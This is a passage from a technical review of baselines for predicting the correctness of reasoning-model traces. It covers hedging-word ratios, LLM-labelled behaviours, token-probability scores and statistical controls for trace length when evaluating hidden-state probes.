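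Pandey and colleagues tested the ratio on seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. Its average AUROC was 0.751, compared with 0.696 for trace length, and it beat length in 15 of the 21 model-benchmark pairs. Most of the advantage came from two benchmarks that mix many subjects or types of task. On the third, GPQA-Diamond, length did slightly better on average. Length may be a worse predictor on mixed benchmarks because some kinds of task need longer traces whether or not the answer is correct.

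The ratio still depends partly on trace length. A trace with 4 hedging words and no checking words has a ratio of 4, and a trace twice as long with the same word frequencies has a ratio of 8. With 4 hedging and 9 checking words, doubling both raises the ratio only from 0.40 to 0.42. The ratio is therefore close to a raw count of hedging words when the model rarely checks its work, and nearly independent of length when it checks often. Pandey and colleagues don't test how much the ratio adds to a length baseline.

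The same gap affects their most striking result. A quarter of the traces contained no hedging words, and 96.1% of those had correct answers, compared with about 80% of all traces. Traces without hedging are probably shorter than average, so the obvious comparison is with the accuracy of the shortest quarter of traces from the same models and benchmarks. The share of traces without hedging also ranged from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models provided only summaries of their reasoning, so these figures partly reflect how the summaries were written.

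The choice of words also matters. When the researchers made the rules for adding phrases to the list up to 50% looser or stricter, the ratio's average AUROC varied by 0.126, more than twice its lead over length. Anyone who tries several lists should choose between them on training questions.

### Labelling what the model does

A researcher can have a language model label the behaviours in each trace instead of counting words. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) did this in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* for 15,282 traces from 15 models on six benchmarks. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and seven of them also accepted images. GPT-4o marked each of nine behaviours as present or absent in each trace. The researchers then computed each behaviour's "lift", the accuracy of traces with the behaviour minus the accuracy of traces without it.

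They also controlled for the question by generating eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems, using a reasoning and a non-reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. The table gives the differences in percentage points for text-only models.

| Behaviour | All traces | Same question, reasoning | Same question, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
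| Corrects an earlier step | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Considers alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expresses uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

Traces that expressed uncertainty were less accurate overall, but for the reasoning model this difference disappeared among traces answering the same question. This is consistent with hard questions producing both doubt and errors. But the label only marks whether a trace expresses any doubt, so the amount of hedging could still be informative.

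Traces with a self-correction were more accurate, whereas Hassid and colleagues found that higher backtracking counts went with lower accuracy. The two measures differ because one useful correction is enough for the self-correction label, while a trace may contain fifty "waits" without correcting anything.

The labels may also be biased, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer while labelling the traces and may have been more likely to credit a correction in a trace that ended correctly. The top row is the most doubtful. When GPT-4o judged that a text model's confidence matched its reasoning, the answer was correct 99.6% of the time. A judge that has the correct answer can more easily label a confident trace overconfident when its answer is wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues note that the judge rarely gave the matching label to lucky guesses, so the label doesn't simply copy correctness, but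 it still isn't a fair baseline. The labelling model should be given only the question and the part of the trace that the probe covers.

Hidden states carry information about hedging and backtracking, as they do about length. In the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, linear probes detected self-correction with an AUROC of 0.73 and expressions of uncertainty with an AUROC of 0.71.

Labels can also describe each sentence's role. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) sorts sentences into eight kinds of episode, such as exploring, analysing and monitoring. For 500 traces, it then predicts correctness from three length measures, the share of tokens in each kind of episode, and the 64 possible transitions between kinds. The regression's penalty pushes weak weights to zero, which is sensible with 75 features and so few traces. Moving from exploring to monitoring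 or analysing was among the strongest signs of a correct answer, which a list of cue words can't capture because it ignores order.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) adjusts for length when it compares 28 labelled elements of reasoning in correct and wrong traces. Twelve were more common in correct traces from both people and models. But logical coherence took up a larger share of correct traces than of wrong ones in people, and the opposite was true in models, which is another reason to fit the weights on the model under test.

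### Stronger ways to read the text

Word counts and labels use only a small part of what a trace contains. Three kinds of classifier can use more of it.

- A word-frequency classifier gives every word in the training traces its own weight. It can find useful words that nobody thought to list. It also learns topic words such as "triangle", so part of its score may come from recognising hard subjects.
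- Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. They work well with a few dozen features, such as length, cue counts and the number of equations. They can learn that a high "wait" count matters only in long traces, which a plain regression misses unless someone adds that combination by hand.
- A fine-tuned language model reads the words in order, so it can notice a contradiction or an arithmetic slip. It needs more training data than the others, and many small models can't take in a trace of 10,000 tokens. Cutting the text to fit may remove both the ending and the information about length.

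The choice of text classifier used as a baseline can change a study's conclusion. Suppose a probe of the hidden states has an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.70 for a cue-word count and 0.82 for a fine-tuned language model that reads the text. A researcher who compared the probe only with the word count might conclude that it had found information absent from the text, when most of its 0.14 lead came from information in the text that the word count had missed.

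The question, the trace so far and the model's weights fully determine a hidden state, so strictly speaking it can't contain anything absent from the text. Someone with the text and the weights could run the text through the model and recover the same hidden states, apart from small rounding differences. A claim that a probe "goes beyond the text" can therefore only mean that the probe outperforms a particular way of reading the text, and a paper should specify which one.

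A fair text baseline should use the same text as the probe, including the question, and be tuned as much. If the researcher tried 30 layers for the probe but one setting for the text classifier, part of the performance gap may come from the extra attempts.

A fine-tuned language model can be a weaker baseline than a regression on length when it has only a few dozen wrong answers to learn from, and Kirin's results show how unstable its score can be. Subhnil and colleagues' baseline of eleven text features came much closer to their probe than a single word count probably would have. It makes sense to train several text baselines, use the training questions to pick the best, and compare the probe with that one.

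## Token probability as a baseline

Token probabilities show whether the model was almost certain to write a particular "wait" or could easily have written something else, while a word list counts both cases the same way. The software running the model already computes these probabilities at every step, so saving them adds almost no overhead.

A linear probe on a model's last layer uses the same hidden state that the model uses to compute next-token probabilities. The model rescales this state, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and converts the results into probabilities. Part of what the probe detects may therefore be the model's confidence in its next token.

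### The main scores

Token confidence is a summary of these probabilities over a stretch of text. Let q₁, …, qₙ be the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens it wrote. The two simplest summaries are

summed log-probability = ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ

mean log-probability = (ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ) / n.

The sum of the token log-probabilities is the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so some papers call it sequence probability. Perplexity is exp(−mean log-probability), so ranking traces from lowest to highest perplexity gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest mean log-probability.

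Other scores also use the candidates that the model didn't write. Entropy is one. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed another, which measures how far the model's distribution is from one that gives every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p₁, …, p_V, it is

self-certainty = −(1/V)·Σ ln(V·pⱼ).

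Zhou and colleagues use a version based on the 20 most likely candidates. They also use the top candidate's log-probability, ln p₁, and the gap between it and the twentieth candidate's, ln p₁ − ln p₂₀. Researchers compute these scores at each position and average them over the trace.

An invented vocabulary of four tokens shows how the scores differ. In both columns, the top candidate has a probability of 0.90.

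| Score at one position | Others: 0.09, 0.009, 0.001 | Others: 0.033 each |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the top candidate | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Entropy | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Self-certainty | 2.15 | 1.19 |
| Gap between first and fourth | 6.80 | 3.30 |

Self-certainty and the gap depend heavily on tokens the model would almost never generate. These two scores predicted errors better than the other two in Zhou and colleagues' tests, though it isn't obvious why such unlikely tokens should help.

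Another practical advantage of the gap is that temperature doesn't change how it ranks a fixed set of traces. Sampling software usually divides the model's raw scores by a temperature before converting them into probabilities, which divides every gap by the same number. Rankings based on the other scores can change, so a paper should state whether it recorded probabilities before or after this step.

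Answer-token probability is the mean log-probability of only the tokens that state the final answer. One can average the other scores over the same tokens.

### Length in sums and averages

Log-probabilities are never above zero, so each extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. At an average of −0.2 per token, a 2,000-token trace has a sum of −400 and an 8,000-token trace has a sum of −1,600. The longer trace would need an average above −0.05 to come out ahead. In general,

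ln(−sum) = ln(length) + ln(−mean),

so ranking by the sum amounts to ranking by length with an adjustment for confidence.

On the ten datasets that Devic and colleagues used, sequence probability had an average AUROC of 0.744 for OpenThinker2-32B, compared with 0.728 for trace length. For Skywork-OR1-32B, the figures were 0.711 and 0.693. Sequence probability beat length on all ten datasets for both models, but usually by only one or two points. Devic and colleagues calculated sequence probability as a sum over tokens, so most of its predictive power may come from length. They don't report the mean over tokens, which would have helped separate the effect of probability from that of length.

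Averaging removes the direct effect of length, but length can still affect the average if longer traces contain a different mix of tokens. Zhou and colleagues sorted tokens into types and found that models are much more certain of digits than of words. The table applies their averages for Qwen3-8B to two invented traces.

| Token type | Mean log-probability of top candidate | Share of trace A (2,000 tokens) | Share of trace B (8,000 tokens) |
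|---|---|---|---|
| Words | −0.230 | 50% | 35% |
| Punctuation and formatting | −0.108 | 20% | 20% |
| Mathematical symbols | −0.072 | 20% | 25% |
| Digits | −0.014 | 10% | 20% |
| Average over the trace | | −0.152 | −0.123 |
| Sum over the trace | | −305 | −983 |

The model assigns each type of token the same probability in both traces. The sum of the log-probabilities is still higher for A because A is shorter, and the average is higher for B because a larger share of its tokens are calculation. The average will rise with length if long traces tend to repeat calculations, and fall if they tend to add discussion.

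One remedy is to average each type of token separately and give the four averages equal weight, which would give A and B the same score. Zhou and colleagues tried this with the gap, and it ranked attempts at the same question better for four of five models, though by at most 0.023. Dropping digits and a small group of unclassified tokens was less reliable, and helped in only eight or nine of 15 combinations of model and dataset, depending on the score.

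A trace's average token probability also depends on the length of its steps. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* that the first token of a reasoning step usually has a low probability, because the text could go in many directions there. In a longer step, that token has less effect on the average. Of two example steps that begin with "But again", the 8-token step has a mean log-probability of −2.15 and the 67-token step has one of −0.41. A trace with many short changes of direction will therefore have a low average, so the average partly reflects how often the model backtracks.

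Wang and colleagues used one model to score other models' text when choosing training data, so the effect may be smaller when a model scores its own trace. They tried two corrections. One drops the first token of every step, which also discards any information in those tokens. The other uses a regression to estimate and remove the effect of the number of steps per token. A correctness baseline can more simply include the mean log-probability, the logarithm of length and the number of steps per token as separate features in its regression.

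Kang and colleagues found that, for an 8-billion-parameter model without reasoning training, longer responses got higher confidence on every averaged measure they plotted except self-certainty. Responses that never reached an answer also tended to have low perplexity, because many of them repeated themselves and repeated text is easy to predict. If unfinished traces stay in the data, mean log-probability may therefore rank some of the worst attempts near the top, and beating that baseline would be weak evidence that a probe works well.

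### Easy questions and correct attempts

Zhou and colleagues used their five models and three benchmarks to compare how well the four averaged scores rank questions by success rate with how well they rank attempts at the same question. In the table, 0.5 is chance level for both.

| Model | Gap: questions | Gap: attempts | Top candidate: questions | Top candidate: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.640 | 0.493 |
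| Qwen3-32B | 0.758 | 0.647 | 0.642 | 0.501 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.776 | 0.656 | 0.775 | 0.667 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.732 | 0.568 | 0.610 | 0.471 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.668 | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Average | 0.740 | 0.615 | 0.659 | 0.528 |

Self-certainty did about as well as the gap, averaging 0.733 for questions and 0.615 for attempts. Negative entropy was close to the top candidate's log-probability, averaging 0.664 and 0.532. All four scores ranked questions better than attempts in every combination of model and dataset, although the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34 of the 60 cases.

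Whether a probe seems to add anything can depend on which score it is compared with. A probe with a within-question AUROC of 0.58 would beat the average for the top candidate's log-probability but not the average for the gap. The best choice of score also depends on the model. For Gemma 4-E4B, the four scores performed almost equally, and for GPT-OSS-20B, none ranked attempts much better than chance.

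Single responses to different questions were also easier to rank than responses to the same question, so averaging over many attempts doesn't fully explain the gap between the two tasks. A more likely reason is that a hard question can make the model less certain throughout a trace, while a mistake may affect only a few tokens and be followed by fluent text. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a model factors a quadratic equation wrongly and then calculates without error. These later steps scored about as well on perplexity as the matching steps of a correct solution. Differences in token type also add noise, which can easily hide the effect of one bad step.

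Part of the advantage also came from questions that a model always or never solved, which only the ranking of questions includes.

### Which part of the trace to score

The two kinds of information are in different parts of the responses. Zhou and colleagues averaged the gap over different parts of the same responses.

| Tokens scored | Ranking questions | Ranking attempts at one question |
|---|---|---|
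| First 1,000 | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Whole response | 0.740 | 0.615 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Last 1,000, without the answer | 0.733 | 0.628 |

The first 1,000 tokens rank questions by difficulty almost as well as the whole response, but they don't help at all in choosing between attempts. The information useful for that choice comes mostly near the end. The best window tested, the last 5% of the response, reached 0.651.

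Scoring only the answer tokens gave an average within-question AUROC of 0.633. This worked better than scoring the reasoning or all the text after it for four of the five models. Gemma 4-E4B did better with all the text after the reasoning. The answer alone was never the best choice when ranking questions. Removing the answer from the last 1,000 tokens made almost no difference, so the surrounding text must carry similar information.

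Zhou and colleagues built a sampling method on this pattern. It generates attempts at a question until 32 have a large enough gap over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has made 256 attempts. It then takes a vote, giving more weight to attempts with a larger gap over their last 500 tokens. The method reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for an ordinary majority vote among 256 attempts, and used 17.6% as many tokens.

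Most of that saving doesn't depend on confidence. An ordinary vote among 32 attempts scored 78.27% with 12.5% of the tokens. Using early confidence to decide how many attempts to generate raised the score only to 78.44% and used more tokens. Weighting the votes by late confidence added another 1.10 points. Late confidence was therefore more useful here, even though it has the lower AUROC.

### How uncertainty changes along a trace

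Averaging token probabilities over a trace hides whether the model became more or less certain as it went. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* keeps some of this information by measuring uncertainty at every token in three ways: the entropy of the next-token distribution; q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the token written; and how strongly q would respond to small changes in the model's weights. It then repeats these measurements for the model's final answer instead of the next token.

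Each of these six series gives five features: the mean over the first quarter of the trace, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a fitted straight line, and how well the line fits. A logistic regression on the resulting 30 features predicted correctness with a highest AUROC of 0.807, for Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. Five features based on next-token entropy alone gave 0.788 for the same model, so a version that needs much less computation predicts almost as well. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, AUROC ranged from 0.519 to 0.799 across the five models.

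The study compares its 30 features with only two other methods. One examines the model's internal computation and had an AUROC of 0.702 for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, against 0.783 for the 30 features. The other, self-certainty averaged over the trace, scored 0.491 for Llama 3.1, which is about chance, so almost any informative predictor would have beaten it. For Qwen 3, self-certainty scored 0.728 and the 30 features scored 0.727.

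The study has no baseline that uses trace length, word counts or the question. Length could matter a good deal, because correct traces tended to show a steeper fall in uncertainty. If the slope is per token, shorter traces would look steeper even if uncertainty fell by the same amount. For example, a fall in entropy from 0.6 to 0.2 has a slope of −0.0004 over 1,000 tokens and −0.0001 over 4,000. The study also generated only one trace per question, so it can't show whether the features distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question or just identify hard questions.

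The first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of 0.801, which the study presents as a sign that errors are detectable early. But 300 tokens can be most of a solution to a grade-school problem, and on Kirin's logic task, 118 of 530 parseable held-out answers stated a conclusion within the first 48 tokens. A fairer test of early detection would report what share of the traces had already finished or stated an answer by token 300.

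### Choosing a score to compare with a probe

A probe that reads the hidden state at the answer should be compared with answer-token probability. The model computes the probability of the first answer token from the last-layer hidden state at the token just before the answer, so a probe that reads that token uses the same position. The probabilities of later answer tokens depend on slightly more text than this probe has, so the first token's probability is worth reporting separately.

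Mean log-probability over the whole trace is too weak a baseline because the answer barely affects it. Suppose a 5,000-token trace ends in a five-token answer, and the mean log-probability of those five tokens drops from −0.05 to −1.5. Their typical probability has fallen from about 95% to 22%, but the mean over the whole trace falls by only 0.0015. Using the Qwen3-8B figures above, that mean would change by 0.011, about seven times as much, if 5% of the trace's tokens were digits instead of words. A probe could beat this baseline just by detecting the model's confidence in its answer.

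Answer-token probability also has weaknesses. A reasoning model has often stated its conclusion before it writes the final answer, and it can copy a wrong conclusion as easily as a right one. This may be why the answer tokens reached only 0.633 in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Measuring the probability where the answer first appears might work better. The score should exclude formatting, such as the box around an answer, and on multiple-choice questions it should compare only the option letters. For free answers, the model may split its probability between equivalent forms such as "1/2" and "0.5", which makes it look less certain than it is.

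A reasonable baseline is a regression on the answer-token probability, the average gap over the last 500 or 1,000 tokens, and the trace length. A probe that reads an earlier token should be compared only with scores computed from the text up to that token. The lowest log-probability in that text is another common feature, but it also depends on length, because longer texts have more chances to contain a very unlikely token.

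### When an interface exposes no probabilities

Anyone who can read a model's hidden states can also compute its token probabilities. A researcher who didn't save them can recover them by running the finished text through the same model once. There is therefore no good reason to omit this baseline from a paper on hidden-state probes.

Users of closed models may see only text, without the token probabilities this baseline needs. Some interfaces return probabilities for a few top candidates, which is enough to compute the top candidate's log-probability and a version of the gap that spans fewer candidates. Zhou and colleagues found that the gap to the eleventh candidate worked nearly as well on average as the gap to the hundredth.

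When token probabilities are unavailable, the simplest substitutes are trace length and word counts, including counts of forking tokens from a list prepared in advance. One can also ask the model to state its confidence, although that means changing the prompt. If the interface accepts a partial response, one can also sample the answer many times from the end of the same trace. The share of samples that match the original answer, with equivalent forms counted together, estimates that answer's probability.

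Token probabilities from a different, open model are a poor substitute for the reasoning model's own. They measure how predictable the text is to the second model, which may assign low probability to an unusual but correct argument and high probability to a common mistake.

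## Controlling for surface features

Once a study has good baselines, the next step is to measure what the hidden states add beyond the surface features. Researchers can do this in four ways: add the hidden states to a fitted baseline, compare only traces of similar length, subtract the part of the probe's score that length predicts, or alter a trace's length and see whether the score changes. These methods measure different things, so they can give quite different figures for the same probe. The examples here use length, but most of the reasoning also applies to word counts and token probabilities.

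### One probe, two correct figures

Suppose a model writes 100 short traces, 80 of them correct, and 100 long traces, 40 of them correct. Traces in the same group have the same length. A length-only score ranks every short trace above every long one. A probe does the same, but it also ranks the correct trace above the incorrect one in 70% of equal-length pairs that contain one of each.

| Correct trace | Wrong trace | Pairs | Wins for length | Wins for the probe |
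|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Long | 80 × 60 = 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Long | Short | 40 × 20 = 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Short | Short | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 800 (all ties) | 1,120 |
| Long | Long | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 1,200 (all ties) | 1,680 |
| All | All | 9,600 | 6,800 | 7,600 |

Length alone has an AUROC of 0.708 (6,800/9,600), and the probe has an AUROC of 0.792 (7,600/9,600), an increase of 0.083 (800/9,600). The probe's within-length AUROC, which uses only pairs of equal length, is 0.70.

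A simple formula links the two figures. If λ is the share of correct-wrong pairs with equal length and W is the within-length AUROC, then

increment = λ·(W − 0.5).

Here λ is 4,000/9,600, or 0.417, and 0.417 × 0.20 = 0.083. Bulut and Zhou and colleagues apply the same algebra to questions instead of lengths. The calculation is exact here because the probe never reverses a ranking based on length. A regression that let strong evidence from the hidden states reverse that ranking would do slightly better, with an AUROC of about 0.795 if that evidence follows a bell curve in each group.

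Both figures are right because the increment is calculated over all pairs, while the within-length AUROC is calculated only over pairs that length cannot rank. The increment therefore includes the 58% of pairs that length already ranks, correctly or not, and whose order the probe does not change.

The probe scores 0.70 on pairs where length scores 0.5, so comparing that 0.70 with length's 0.708 understates the probe's advantage over a token count. Adding the probe to a system that already uses length improves the score by 0.083, a smaller gain than the 0.70 might suggest.

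The AUROC gained by adding a probe to length is misleading on its own because it depends on how many pairs of correct and incorrect traces have the same length. If 95 of 100 short traces and 5 of 100 long ones were correct, length would have an AUROC of 0.95, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 among traces of equal length would add only 0.019. If every trace had the same length, that probe would add 0.20. So a small gain may mean that the hidden states contain little information about correctness beyond length, or that length was already a very good predictor on that dataset.

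### The increment over a fitted baseline

Let B stand for a trace's surface features and h for its hidden state. The researcher fits one model to B and another to B and h together, both on the training questions, and scores the held-out questions:

increment = AUROC(B, h) − AUROC(B).

Comparing a baseline model that uses only surface features with a combined model that also uses hidden states shows whether hidden states improve predictions when the surface features are already available. The comparison assumes that the baseline model gets all the useful information out of the surface features, and that the combined model can use those features just as well.

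Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give this procedure a formal basis. They contrast it with a common practice in which researchers test the hidden states and the baseline separately and subtract one performance from the other, Perf(h) − Perf(B). Imagine hidden states that encode only the exceptions to a rule the baseline captures. Exceptions are rare, so the hidden states predict worse than the baseline on their own and the difference is negative, even though they contain exactly what the baseline lacks. Conditional probing computes

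Perf(B, h) − Perf(B, 0),

where 0 is a vector of zeros that takes the place of the hidden states.

Hewitt and colleagues measure performance by log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the true label). Their difference then estimates

I(h → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, h).

Y is the label, and H is the lowest expected log loss that a chosen family of predictors, such as logistic regressions, can reach. In the 200-trace example, H is 0.971 bits without features and 0.846 bits with length. Conditional probing measures how far adding the hidden states lowers H below 0.846 bits.

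The definition has to specify a family of predictors because a predictor with unlimited computing power could work out the hidden states from the text and the model's weights. The result describes only what predictors in that family can use, and both sides of the subtraction should use the same family.

The choice between simple subtraction and conditional probing can change a conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues predicted parts of speech from two layers of ELMo, an older language model, using word identity as the baseline. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the decline measured by subtraction was therefore in information that the baseline already had.

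A weak baseline model makes the probe look better than it is. Subhnil and colleagues fitted two models to the same eleven text features. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.755 on the smaller language model's traces and 0.738 on the larger one's, while boosted trees had 0.778 and 0.773. The researchers had decided beforehand that the probe must beat the strongest baseline by 0.05. The probe beat the trees by about 0.04 on both sets of traces, so it failed. It beat the regression by 0.06 and 0.07, so it would have passed if that had been the only baseline.

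A baseline that uses only length can still be too simple. In the earlier example where medium-length traces were the most accurate, ranking the three groups by accuracy rather than by length raised length's AUROC by 0.14. If the baseline includes length only as a linear term, and the hidden states encode length in a way that lets the probe fit the nonlinear relationship, the probe could improve on the baseline by that much without using any information beyond length.

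Omitting features from the baseline also inflates the increment over it. On Kirin's second set of logic questions, the increment was 0.153 when the baseline used only token log-probabilities and 0.053 when it also included facts about the question. Part of that drop comes from correcting a separate fault in the combined model.

### How a combined model can lose the baseline

Kirin's original combined model started from 24,576 hidden-state entries and four or five surface features. It compressed them together with principal component analysis, which replaces many numbers with a few directions that keep as much of the variation as possible. The surface features contribute almost nothing to the variation among so many numbers, and on the first 170 questions they kept 0.011% of the weight.

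The combined model therefore scored about the same as the hidden states alone. In several of Kirin's comparisons, the two AUROCs match to three decimal places, which is a warning sign to look for in other papers. The supposed increment was Perf(h) − Perf(B), the subtraction that conditional probing replaces.

This error tends to hide a real contribution from the hidden states when the baseline is strong. On the second logic set, the baseline with question features had an AUROC of 0.681 and the hidden states had 0.683, so the faulty method would have given an increment of about 0.002. Kirin's corrected method compresses only the hidden states and then appends the surface features unchanged. The combination then had an AUROC of 0.734, an increment of 0.053 over the baseline, though the interval for the increment just includes zero.

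A penalty on large weights can cause a milder version of the same problem, because it may shrink the surface features' weights along with the thousands of other weights. One solution is to give the combined model the probe's score as a single extra feature, as Subhnil and colleagues do with their boosted trees. The scores used to fit the combined model should come from probes trained on different questions. Otherwise the probe will look more reliable than it is, and the combined model will rely on it too much.

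There is also a quick test for lost features, which is to add the correct label to B as if it were a surface feature and refit the combined model. Its AUROC should rise to nearly 1, whereas in a model like Kirin's original one it would hardly change.

### Comparing traces of similar length

Real traces rarely have exactly equal lengths, so researchers sort them into length bins and count only the pairs within a bin:

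within-length AUROC = Σ winsₖ / Σ pairsₖ.

Here k indexes the bins. The result shows whether the probe can tell a correct trace from a wrong one of about the same length, provided that length no longer predicts correctness within a bin. *U-Space* reports length-controlled figures next to ordinary ones.

If the bins are too wide, length still predicts correctness within them. Suppose one bin runs from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, with traces spread evenly across it, and the chance of a correct answer falls steadily from 80% at one end to 40% at the other. Length has an AUROC of 0.64 inside that bin, so a probe that uses only length would appear to pass the test. Splitting the range into five bins of 1,000 tokens lowers length's AUROC inside each bin to about 0.53. Evaluations should report length's within-bin AUROC next to the probe's, because a value well above 0.5 for length means the bins are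 too wide.

Narrow bins leave few pairs, and bins with only a handful of wrong traces give erratic results. Subhnil and colleagues checked whether their probe missed errors more often in one kind of wrong trace than in another. They binned the traces by length and by how solvable the problem was at the start, and kept only bins with at least 30 traces of the rarer kind. The difference had the same sign in all five bins for the smaller model and in seven of eight for the larger. The exception had only 33 traces of the rarer kind.

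Matching controls length very tightly by pairing each correct trace with a wrong one of nearly the same length. The result is the share of pairs in which the correct trace scores higher. But matching can exclude most of the data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which studies how models represent reasoning and memorized facts, matched mathematics problems to factual questions of almost identical length and had only 20 usable examples left.

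Even 20 matched pairs would give only an imprecise estimate. If the correct trace scored higher in 14 of them, the share would be 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five points would take more than 300 independent pairs. Allowing the traces in a pair to differ in length by, say, 5% or 10% is usually better than requiring near equality, as long as the study also reports how often the shorter trace is the correct one.

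Matching also changes the mix of traces. In the 200-trace example, it would yield 20 short pairs and 40 long ones and drop 60 correct short traces and 20 wrong long traces. Short pairs would make up a third of the result instead of 40%. If the probe works better on long traces, the matched figure will be higher than the binned one for that reason alone.

### Regressing length out of the score

Residualization keeps all the traces and adjusts the score instead. Let p be the probe's predicted probability, s its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and N the trace length. The researcher fits

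ŝ = a + b·ln N

on the training questions, then computes the AUROC of the residual, r = s − ŝ, on the held-out ones. Log-odds suit this regression better than probabilities, which bunch up near 0 and 1. Several features can go into it at once. Subhnil and colleagues use trace length, difficulty, the source of the problem, the length of the answer and whether the answer is a number.

The residual's AUROC shows whether the part of the score that these features can't predict still ranks correct traces above wrong ones. The procedure assumes that the regression has the right functional form.

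Residualization can also remove some of the probe's information about correctness. In the 200-trace example, it amounts to subtracting each group's average score, and short traces have a higher average partly because more of them are correct. If the probe's scores are bell-shaped within each group, the residual has an AUROC of about 0.67, not 0.70.

Including correctness in the regression avoids this:

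ŝ = a + b·ln N + c·Y,

where Y is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one. The researcher then subtracts only b·ln N from the held-out scores, which requires no held-out labels. In the example, with a separate constant for each length group in place of b·ln N, the AUROC returns to 0.70. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* uses a regression of this form to compare features such as hedging in correct and wrong attempts, with an extra constant for each task item.

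### Curved relations

A straight-line correction for length leaves some of its effect in the residual if the true relation is curved. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) show how much the choice of correction can matter. They study the path that a model's hidden states follow as it writes. One of their measures, directness, is the distance from the start of the path to its end, divided by the length of the path.

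Longer paths are less direct for purely mechanical reasons. A random walk of N steps typically ends about √N steps from where it started, so its directness is about 1/√N, or 0.1 after 100 steps, 0.05 after 400 and 0.025 after 1,600. A straight line fitted to these values against length is too low for short and long paths and too high in between, so its residuals still depend on length.

Reasoning models' paths were less direct on harder competitive programming problems, with a median correlation of −0.73 between directness and difficulty. After Gjølbye and colleagues regressed directness on ln N, the correlation became +0.41. They repeated the analysis with three other corrections: a regression on 1/√N, a regression of the logarithm of the measure on ln N, and a comparison within length bins. The table gives the rank correlation between each set of results and the ln N version, both for directness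 and for curvature variability, which reflects how unevenly the path bends.

| Correction | Directness | Curvature variability |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on 1/√N | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| Logarithm of the measure on ln N | −0.003 | +0.95 |
| Length bins | −0.62 | +0.50 |

For directness, the log-log correction ordered the results in an unrelated way, and binning tended to reverse the order. The gap between reasoning models and ordinary ones remained under all four corrections, but its size varied. Researchers who tried only ln N and 1/√N would have seen near-perfect agreement and might have stopped there, but the two curves are so similar that their agreement means little.

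Agreement between length corrections doesn't prove that they have removed the effect of length. The corrections agree better for curvature variability, but its residuals on the programming problems still correlated moderately with length after the ln N correction.

Averaging the residuals in ten groups, from the shortest traces to the longest, will reveal any curve the regression missed. Their linear correlation with ln N can't reveal it, because an ordinary regression forces that correlation to zero on the training data whatever the true shape of the relationship. A more flexible fit, such as a spline (a smooth curve made of short pieces), usually removes the leftover curve.

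### Changing the length of a trace

Binning and regression only compare traces that the model happened to write, and long traces may differ from short ones in many other ways. An intervention changes the length while the question and the answer stay the same:

effect of length = average of s(lengthened trace) − s(original trace).

Lengthening the reasoning with added text shows whether length itself changes the probe's score, as long as the text doesn't alter anything else that affects it. *U-Space* describes a test of this kind, which extends the reasoning by inserting counting.

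The effect of adding filler gives a rough idea of how much length contributes. Suppose 1,000 tokens of filler lower the log-odds by 0.05, and wrong traces are on average 4,000 tokens longer than correct ones. Length would then account for a difference of 0.2, which is a fifth of the gap if the average log-odds of correct and wrong traces differ by 1.0. This assumes that filler affects the score as much as ordinary text does, which is doubtful. Filler can also push the hidden states into regions absent from the probe's training data, where the probe's output may mean little.

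It is therefore better to test several kinds of added text than just one. A wordier version of the same steps is probably closest to natural variation. Researchers should also check whether the added text changes the answer-token probability, because filler that lowers that probability has changed more than length.

The complementary experiment holds length fixed and changes the content. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces at each tenth of their length, gave each partial trace back to the model and forced an immediate answer. They then replaced the partial trace with other text of the same length. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with no reasoning, across five models and two multiple-choice benchmarks.

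| Text in place of the reasoning | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own full trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Ballon and colleagues measured the model's answers, but a researcher could feed the same four kinds of text to a probe. If the probe's score falls with the number of random tokens about as fast as it falls with the length of real traces, the probe depends mostly on length. If shuffled tokens get nearly the same score as the original trace, the probe depends on which words appear and hardly at all on the argument in the trace.

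### When length is part of the signal

If uncertainty makes a model write more, controlling for length also removes part of the signal the probe is supposed to detect, a problem statisticians call over-control.

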